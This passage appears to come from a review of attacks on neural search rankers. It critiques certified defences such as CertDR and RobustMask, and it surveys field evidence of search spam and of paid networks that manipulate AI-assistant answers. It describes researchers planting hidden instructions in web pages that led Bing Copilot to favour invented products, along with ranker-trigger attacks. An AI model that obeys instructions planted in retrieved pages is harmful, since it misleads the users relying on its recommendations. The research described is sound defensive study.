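This condition is hard to meet. If 20 words in a passage have synonyms and each swap list overlaps by 98%, $o_d$ is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 0.33. The tenth result would then have to lead the eleventh by about a third of the whole scale, plus another 0.086 to allow for sampling error, even with 1,000 random copies.

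With BERT as the ranker, Wu and colleagues certified the top ten for 9.5% of 200 queries on passages and 3.0% on documents. The rate doesn't fall steadily as $K$ grows, because it depends on the gap at position $K$. They certified the top five for 15.0% of the passage queries but the top four for only 7.5%.

CertDR also lowers ranking quality. MRR@10 on documents fell from 0.443 to 0.364, and to 0.226 if the ranker hadn't been trained on texts with random swaps. In tests by Liu and colleagues, BERT with CertDR scored 0.320 on ordinary passage lists, slightly below the 0.323 that undefended BERT scored under attack. On these figures, adopting CertDR would lower the quality of every search about as much as the attack lowers the quality of the searches it hits.

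In return, PRADA raised 57.4% of attacked passages instead of 91.4%, and 40.0% of attacked documents instead of 96.7%. The lower figures count only certified lists, which are probably the easiest to defend. At the certification rates above, they cover about 30 passage queries and six document queries.

The main objection to CertDR is that its proof requires the defender to know the attacker's synonyms. In the experiments, the swap lists came from the same dictionary that the attack used. The certificate covers any number of replacements from that dictionary, but it does not cover even one misspelling, inserted phrase or word from outside it.

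### Hiding random words

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues removed the need to know the synonyms when defending programs that sort texts into categories. RobustMask adapts their idea to search. It makes many copies of a page, hides random words in each, and combines the ranker's judgements of the copies. The RobustMask paper describes this as a vote on which of two pages is more relevant, though its prediction algorithm averages the copies' scores. Language models such as BERT learn by guessing hidden words, so they cope with gaps better than one might expect.

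If a copy hides every word the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original page, and the attack can't affect it. For a text of $T$ words with $R$ of them altered, a copy that keeps $k$ random words hides all the altered ones with probability

$$\frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

If a 60-word passage has six altered words, a copy that keeps 18 words at random hides all six about 10% of the time. A copy that keeps only six words hides them about 52% of the time, but it leaves the ranker little to judge by. It might keep "passport", "the", "within" and "office" but lose "three weeks".

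The chance is roughly the share of hidden words raised to the power $R$, so it falls quickly as the attacker changes more words. Even with 90% of the words hidden, a 12-word sentence written over part of the same passage would be completely hidden in only about 25% of copies.

Results for text classification show that heavy masking lowers accuracy. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, *MaskPure* (2024) reports that hiding 40% of words let the method of Zeng and colleagues guarantee that changing one word would not alter the topic assigned to a typical article. Hiding 90% extended the guarantee to five changed words but reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1%. Masking probably harms relevance judgements more than topic classification, because many words in an article indicate its topic, while a single phrase may answer a query.

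### A problem with the printed proof

This probability leads directly to a limit on what an attacker can gain. Copies that hide every altered word score the same as before. The other copies can each gain at most 1, so the average score can rise by at most

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

In the example, that is about 0.90 with 18 words kept and 0.48 with six.

The RobustMask paper uses the same $\Delta$, but its theorem limits the rise to $\alpha\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the average score of the altered page and $\alpha$ is $1/\binom{T}{k}$, the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words. For 60 words with 18 kept, $\alpha$ is about one in 900 trillion. The theorem would therefore mean that no attack could have a measurable effect.

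A counterexample shows that this is wrong. If a ranker scores 1 when it can see any of six trigger words and 0 otherwise, an attacker who puts all six into the passage raises its average score from 0 to about 0.90. The error seems to come from counting the same probability twice, because $\Delta$ already accounts for how likely each set of visible words is.

Liu and colleagues presumably didn't use $\alpha$ as printed when they ran the experiments. If they had, almost every list would have passed, even against an attacker who replaced every word, but they reported much lower pass rates.

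Another problem is that the theorem defines $\beta$ using the attacked page, which the defender doesn't have when issuing a certificate. The printed algorithm instead estimates $\beta$ from the page's original words. But an attacker chooses new words to score higher than the old ones, so a limit that holds against every attacker has to assume the worst case, $\beta = 1$.

Both problems affect the paper's main claim, that it certifies over 20% of candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content. In a 60-word passage, 30% is 18 words. With 90% of the words hidden, about nine copies in ten would still show at least one changed word. The tenth result would need to lead the eleventh by about 0.9 out of 1, and it's hard to believe that a fifth of lists have such a gap there. If the copies voted instead, the attacker could change nine votes in ten in the worst case. A majority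 would be safe only if each copy kept a single word.

The paper also reports a certified robust query rate of 58% for the top ten, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. Even if the proof were sound, the two certificates would cover different attacks. CertDR's covers any number of replacements from a known list, while RobustMask's covers a limited number of replacements with any words. The 58% and the 20% are best treated as unconfirmed until someone repairs the proof and repeats the calculation.

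### How RobustMask did against real attacks

The attack tests don't depend on the proof. They appear to measure whether an attack can move a passage from just outside the top ten to above the one in tenth place. The paper calls the results defence success rates but treats lower figures as better, so they must be attack success rates.

| Ranker | Query pasted in | Natural collision | PAT | PRADA |
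|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| RobustMask, 30% hidden | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% hidden | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

These are large improvements, and they cover very different kinds of attack without any training on attack texts. Hiding most of the words is especially effective against a pasted query, which fails when it is hidden. PAT's success rate was already low in this test, so its fall from 29.3% to 9.8% represents about eight passages. Results were less favourable in a second test, on the boundary of the top 20, where PAT succeeded 24.4% of the time without a defence, 26.8% with 60% of words hidden, and 24.4% with 90% hidden.

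According to the paper's introduction, RobustMask reduces PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. The 57.4% matches PRADA's success rate against CertDR on certified passage lists, where its rate against undefended BERT was 91.4%. It also counts passages that rise by any amount, whereas the RobustMask tests seem to count only those that cross a boundary. The 16.7% doesn't appear in the paper's results tables, where the lowest figures for BERT against PRADA are 23.8% for the top ten and 21.4% for the top 20. RobustMask may well protect better than CertDR, but this comparison can't show by how much.

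Liu and colleagues report a loss of 1% to 2% of MRR@10 and NDCG@10 on ordinary searches. On the MS MARCO development queries, hiding 60% of words lowered MRR@10 only from 0.343 to 0.341. On the 43 TREC 2019 queries, it lowered MRR@10 from 0.857 to 0.836, while NDCG@10 rose slightly. This comparison leaves out 90%, the setting that gives the best protection. Liu and colleagues also plot the TREC results for a range of settings and describe most of the declines as minor, but 43 queries are few for measuring a small loss.

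For BGE, a ranker that compares numerical representations of the query and the page, hiding 90% of words cut the success rate of every attack in the top-ten test to 0.0%. This result is hard to interpret because a ranker that could no longer tell pages apart might also resist every attack, and the paper again gives no figures for how well BGE ranks ordinary results with those words hidden.

RobustMask also greatly increases the computation needed for ranking. The experiments used 50, 100 or 200 masked copies of each passage, and ranking quality differed little between these settings. For 100 candidates, even the smallest number means scoring 5,000 copies instead of 100 passages. Liu and colleagues say that the overhead is low and that graphics processors can share the work, but they report no timings. They compared the numbers of copies only on the TREC queries because the larger MS MARCO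 set would have taken too long, which suggests that the extra computation is considerable. An engine with a ranker like BGE could avoid much of this work at query time by processing each page's masked copies in advance.

### Insertions, long pages and new pages

Both certificates compare two texts of equal length, position by position, and count the words that differ. This suits PRADA's synonym substitutions, but most of the strongest attacks insert text, which changes the length.

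If someone adds *renewal* to the front of the five-word text "passport office issues replacement booklets", the result has six words and falls outside the definition. RobustMask's tests deal with this by cutting the same amount of text from the end, which gives "renewal passport office issues replacement". The attacker has added one word, but all five positions now differ from the original. By the proof's measure, a short trigger at the start of a passage therefore changes nearly the whole passage, so no certificate for 30% of the words would cover it. Tests against PAT and natural collisions still show that masking helps against such triggers, but they are experimental evidence rather than a proof.

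A ranker might be able to cover insertions if it deleted the hidden words instead of leaving a marker in each gap, and always kept the same number of words. A copy with none of the inserted words would then look exactly like a copy of the original page. With six words added to a passage of 60 and 18 kept, this would happen about 14% of the time. The limit on the attacker's gain would be loose, but it would hold wherever the words were inserted.

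Percentage guarantees also become harder to achieve as pages get longer, and the RobustMask experiments used only short passages. Changing 30% of a 600-word page means changing 180 words, and the chance that a masked copy showing 60 words includes none of them is far below one in a million. For such a page, a realistic certificate would cover only a handful of changed words, fewer than one IDEM sentence contains.

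These guarantees do not cover new pages, including those written from scratch to win rank. A certificate compares an altered page with its earlier version. If a page contained a trigger when it first appeared, there is no clean version to compare, and the ranker treats the manipulated text as the original. A new page can also change which results sit at positions $K$ and $K+1$, so the engine would have to recalculate the certificate.

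### Stable rankings can be wrong

A certificate shows that certain changes won't bring a page into the top ten, but not that the pages already there belong there. A ranker that ignored text and sorted pages by publication date would qualify for every such certificate and be useless. If a spam page already holds third place, a certificate doesn't remove it, and the certified resistance to changes may keep it above a better page whose owner improves the text.

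The limit on changes also applies to honest page owners. Suppose the page in 11th place gives an out-of-date waiting time for passport renewals, and its owner corrects the two words that state it. A sound RobustMask certificate covering two words would guarantee that the correction couldn't move the page into the top ten, even if it were now the only page with the right answer and should rank there.

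CertDR's guarantee covers only swaps between words that are meant to be synonyms. This narrow scope is an advantage because a page's rank shouldn't change much when its meaning stays the same. RobustMask doesn't rely on a synonym list, so it protects against more attacks, but its guarantee also covers edits that turn a wrong answer into a right one, which should change the page's rank.

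## Observation of live search results and AI answers

Outsiders can repeat the same searches for months and record what kinds of page rank well. They can also plant a harmless false claim and check whether an AI answer repeats it. However, they can't see which of a search engine's defences removed a page.

### A year of product reviews

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) studied searches for product reviews. These searches attract manipulation because many review pages contain affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission when a reader follows one and buys something.

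The researchers built 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from two public lists of product categories. They saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this on 24 August 2022, then about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. As a baseline, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses BM25 to rank 200 million popular web pages.

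A simple program classified pages as reviews based on phrases in their headings, and was right for 79% of a sample of 200. Two of the researchers sorted the websites that appeared most often by hand. They labelled a site "spam" if it consisted of product lists that seemed to be generated, and a "review farm" if it published low-effort buying guides in bulk alongside some editorial content.

| | Google (Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
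|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Results classified as reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Frequent sites labelled spam | 4 of 45 (9%) | 14 of 62 (23%) | 19 of 62 (31%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Frequent sites labelled review farms | 7 of 45 (16%) | 9 of 62 (15%) | 9 of 62 (15%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

The spam shares count websites, not results, so 9% for Google doesn't mean 9% of its results were spam. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so they add little independent evidence. The paper's abstract claims that the majority of all search results use affiliate marketing, but the shares in the table are all below half. The introduction makes a narrower claim, about high-ranking product reviews.

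ChatNoir searches a fixed collection of popular pages, and nobody writes spam for it, so its low spam share doesn't show that word matching resists spam better than modern ranking does. ChatNoir also found fewer of the reviews that these searches were meant to find.

### What went with a high rank

Bevendorff and colleagues averaged each page feature at each of the 20 result positions, then correlated the averages with position. The correlation for affiliate links was −0.99, meaning that the average number of links fell very steadily down the list. Higher-ranked pages were also longer, easier to read and slightly more repetitive.

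Averaging removes the differences between individual pages, so a correlation this strong is less impressive than it sounds. On Google, pages had on average only about one fewer affiliate link for every five places further down the results. The researchers state that none of their features can predict where a particular page will rank.

The correlation doesn't show that affiliate links or aggressive optimisation caused the high ranks either. Reviews were also more common near the top, with a correlation of −0.98, which is presumably what someone searching for the "best headphones" wants. Since many reviews carry affiliate links, an engine that ranked reviews higher regardless of links could produce much the same pattern.

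The researchers measured keyword stuffing by how much the keywords in a page's headings recurred in its text, and were surprised to find the least overlap in the highest-ranked pages. After looking at some of the pages, they suggested that the top ones were often thin lists of products under generic headings. A filter for this kind of repetition would therefore have flagged more low-ranked pages than high-ranked ones.

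### The short life of Google's gains

Google made 11 substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often disappeared from its results within two weeks of an update, and several never came back. But pages with many affiliate links slowly regained ground between updates. The researchers tracked the number of affiliate links that only 5% of pages exceeded. On Google, this number dropped after September 2022, again in February 2023 and slightly in April, and rose slowly in between.

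The largest effect, which is also the hardest to attribute, appeared between the first two collections, nine weeks apart. Bevendorff and colleagues credit it to the combination of two Google updates, one to how Google judges helpful content and one to how it judges product reviews. Because they collected no results in between, they couldn't separate the effects of the updates from each other or from anything else that changed in those weeks.

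Bing's figure fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Bing discloses less about its updates than Google does, so Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against spam or had benefited from Google's updates, which may have made some spam sites not worth running.

The researchers conclude that search engines and spammers are in a constant struggle that neither side wins for long. The evidence doesn't support a simple "yes" to the question in their title, because Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. But the variety of words on the average page fell at all three engines. The researchers take this as a sign of lower quality, though it may partly reflect longer pages, since longer texts naturally repeat more words.

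The study ended before Google's November 2023 reviews update, as Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* notes. No replication seems to have been published.

The successful spam sites relied on reputation and volume. Some began as plausible review sites and later switched to publishing masses of product lists copied from Amazon's search results. Others used the addresses of older, legitimate sites, which their owners had probably sold or lost to hackers. Established magazines also did well with separate sections of low-quality reviews. The study could not have detected neural triggers, because one added sentence would hardly change its counts of words, links and headings.

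### Competitions between authors

On the live web, researchers rarely know who edited a page or why. Ranking competitions avoid this problem by asking people to compete for the top rank by editing documents over several rounds. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for such competitions, reports that students in the earliest controlled ones learned to imitate the documents that had ranked highest in previous rounds.

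*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) credits this finding to Raifer and colleagues and calls the strategy "mimicking the winner". The same strategy has since appeared in contests between people and language models, and between language models alone. It makes the competing documents more alike, so searchers get less variety even if each document reads well.

EMPRA, the attack that models new text on the top result, automates roughly what the students worked out. They needed only the previous round's ranking, not a surrogate model or knowledge of the ranker. A filter would struggle to penalise this strategy because legitimate pages that answer the same question well also resemble each other.

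*RLRF* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models given a few examples did about as well as human authors in a single round of a ranking competition. It then trains models on the ranker's feedback to compete over many rounds, and reports that they outperform models given only examples.

These competitions are more realistic than most attack experiments in one respect, because every author can respond to the others. But contestants get a new ranking after each round, while a site owner may wait days or weeks to see how an edit affected a page's ranking.

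### Invented products and a hot-dog champion

AI answers add a stage to search, in which a language model selects what to use from the retrieved pages. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this stage on the live services Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 web pages about fictitious products, some of which contained instructions to the language model in text too small and pale for a visitor to notice.

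In one test, Bing chose between an invented camera and cameras from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of cases without a hidden instruction and 59.4% with one, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. In another test, Bing recommended two invented cameras every time when neither page contained an instruction. After an instruction was added to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, because it recommended the other less often than before.

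Nestaas and colleagues then varied how many of four competing pages carried an attack. An honest page always stood to gain by attacking too, but as more pages did so, all of them were recommended less often than if none had. When several pages attacked at once, Claude 3 Opus, which they accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything. AI companies and honest sellers therefore share an interest in a defence, though no single seller benefits from choosing not to attack.

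In most of these tests, the researchers asked the service to search only their own website, because its pages would not have ranked in an ordinary search. The results therefore show how a language model treats manipulated text after retrieving it, but not how easily an attacker can get that text retrieved. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The tests are also old. The researchers warned the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was working on further protections.

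In a simpler test in 2026, which used no hidden text, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a false article on his own website that called him a "world-champion competitive hot-dog eater". According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, his investigation found that misleading pages could influence answers from Google's AI Overviews and other major chatbots, and his page did so within a day. In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights programme showed a commercial service that, within days, got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind.

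These demonstrations are good evidence of cause and effect, because no one else had a reason to write about an invented product or title. They are probably also easy cases, because a false claim about a popular phone would have to compete with thousands of other pages.

Ethics also limits what researchers can test. Search Engine Journal reports that in a study of AI agents that search repeatedly to write a report, the researchers wouldn't plant false material where ChatGPT Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research might find it. They measured only how often these tools cited user-generated content, which Gemini did 12.1% of the time. This measures possible exposure to planted posts but not whether any would succeed.

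### A network of paid articles

The most detailed evidence of manipulation in practice comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a business that sells generative engine optimisation (GEO), or getting clients mentioned in AI answers. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts posted them. They then searched for the other clients those accounts promoted, found more accounts posting about the same clients, and repeated the process.

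This led to 1,985 accounts on three publishing platforms, with 466,357 articles that the researchers classified as paid promotion. They had ordered two of these articles themselves and inferred that the rest were paid for from the titles, the text and the accounts' behaviour. A person who checked 153 articles from one platform agreed with the labels in 89% of cases.

Most of the clients sold ordinary goods and services. The main format was the listicle, an article that ranks or recommends products, usually with the client listed first. In the core group of accounts on Bilibili, one of the platforms, listicles grew from 16% of paid articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, but the median Bilibili account had only nine followers. The articles were evidently meant for search engines and AI assistants to find.

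In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put ten questions of the kind buyers ask to nine AI assistants. They used three rules to estimate how many of the 1,580 pages cited in answers to nine of the questions came from the network:

- On the strictest rule, the author had to be a known network account, and 4.5% of pages qualified.
- Adding pages whose title or byline matched the network's articles raised the share to 7.2%.
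- Adding every page that named the client raised it to 20%, but this also counts genuine coverage.

The assistants differed widely in how often they cited the network. Baidu's Wenxin got 18% of its cited pages from the network even on the strictest rule, largely through a publishing platform that Baidu owns. ChatGPT's share was 0% on the first two rules and 16% on the third. The paper states that all nine assistants cited the network's articles, but the only evidence for ChatGPT is that it cited pages naming the clients.

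Repetition can shape an AI answer. In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles over about two years naming the client, a bicycle brand. Many of the articles presented a "one king and four queens" ranking with the client as king. When asked to rank road bikes, Wenxin gave this hierarchy in two of three attempts. Of the 98 references for its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

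It's harder to say how well the campaigns work in general. In a second test with 14 clients and eight assistants, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named a leading competitor. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without the campaigns, and some clients had independent coverage. Clients that published more articles were not named more often. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it and 15% otherwise, but a well-known brand would appear more often in both cited pages and answers anyway.

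### Catching the network rather than the article

Tang and colleagues conclude that checking content is not enough to stop such networks, and their data on closing paragraphs support this. Among the listicles that assistants cited, 42% of the 106 pages linked to the network named a brand again in the last paragraph, compared with 16% of the 525 pages with no known link. A filter that flagged pages for this repetition would flag about 45 network pages and 84 others, so about two in three flags would be wrong.

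Signals from outside the text are more distinctive. The researchers compared article titles and found that 14% of the articles had a near-identical title on another account. One top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Certain pairs of accounts copied each other's articles across platforms, typically within 32 minutes. The spam filters and detectors tested on single passages would not pick up these signals, but a company that runs both a search engine and a publishing platform could easily check for them.

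The network also adapted when its methods became public. After the television programme used ranked lists as its example, the share of paid articles with ranking titles on the core Bilibili accounts fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall.

The bicycle campaign kept its rankings until September, then changed within days. Many of its new articles warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then gave the client's "real" position. A regulator had criticised GEO marketing that month, but the researchers can't show that this caused the change.

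### Companies that rank themselves first

Outside China, the best-documented tactic is the self-promoting listicle, in which a company publishes a list of the best products in its field and puts its own first. Some companies also agree to include one another in their lists, according to Search Engine Journal. Most of the evidence on whether the tactic still works comes from SEO consultants and software firms. They have data that academics lack, but they also sell advice or tools whose value depends on whether it works.

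Lily Ray, an SEO consultant who advises companies whose sites have lost rank, believes Google has acted against the tactic. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026), she examined AI Overviews for 100 searches for the "best" business software on three dates between April and June 2026. Google cited a company's own list 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) the answer didn't recommend that company. It often recommended better-known rivals from the same list instead.

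Ray concludes that a small company's list can act as a vote for its competitors. But those competitors were mostly market leaders, which Google might well have recommended anyway. She also has no figures from before April, so the 69% can't show that anything changed. The remaining 31% might even be a success for the tactic if Google would otherwise rarely have recommended such companies. Testing this would require comparing them with similar companies that publish no lists.

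She also reports that dozens of sites with many self-promoting lists began losing search traffic around 20 January 2026, though Google announced no update. These sites had often mass-produced pages with AI as well, so the lists may not have been the cause.

In August 2026, Growth Memo, a newsletter by search adviser Kevin Indig, compared Google's results for 2,400 searches with those from January. Listicles of all kinds fell from about 19–20% of first-place results to 15–16%. Indig could not attribute the fall to self-promotion, and 62% of the lists written by vendors had gained estimated traffic since January. If he drew these lists from pages that still ranked in August, the figure excludes any that Google had removed, so Google may still have cracked down on the worst ones.

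Other firms disagree about what happened. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* analysed more than 2 million citations in AI answers and reported a 30% monthly decline for listicles. Clearscope's *Bad News* found a decline across several kinds of content and rejects the idea of a crackdown, arguing that people see and visit fewer pages when AI Overviews answer their questions directly. The two firms seem to have measured different things, so both could be right.

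In November 2026, Google told marketing executives to stop publishing "Top 10" listicles, but the example it gave was a generic advice article. Neither that advice nor Google's guide to AI search mentions companies that rank themselves first in their own lists, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*.

The evidence suggests that listicles lost some ground in Google's results during 2026, but it doesn't show that Google can recognise self-promotion. Companies can also promote themselves through other sites' lists. Ray, writing in Search Engine Journal in October 2026, says that several firms openly sell mentions and places in these lists, usually without any sign that they will be disclosed as paid. Without disclosure, a reader or a filter would have no obvious way to tell that the company at the top had bought its position.

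### Whether anyone uses optimised triggers

None of these field studies identified a trigger that someone had optimised against a neural ranker. This is weak evidence that nobody uses such triggers, because none of the studies was designed to find them. A reader might notice a fragment such as *torvolf*, but a sentence from IDEM would look like ordinary marketing.

Spammers may have little need for triggers. Unlike most laboratory attackers, they first have to get a page onto the candidate list, and an article written entirely around a buyer's question can match the query in words and meaning. In 2026, half of the core Bilibili accounts' listicle titles repeated the query's keyword, and 63% promised a ranking. Publishing hundreds of such articles also gives an AI assistant apparent agreement between independent sources, which a sentence on one page can't do.

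Trial and error could also produce optimised text without a surrogate model. Marketing tools now record which pages AI answers cite, so a vendor can reuse the templates that get cited and drop the rest. On the core Bilibili accounts, the share of listicle titles that included the year rose from 11% in 2021 to 51% in 2026. The vendors may have learned that including the year works, or may have copied one another.

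Researchers could look for triggers more directly by collecting archived versions of pages that suddenly rose in rank. They could delete the newly added sentences one at a time, rescoring the page each time with several public rerankers. If one sentence accounted for most of the score, people would have to judge whether it helped the reader.
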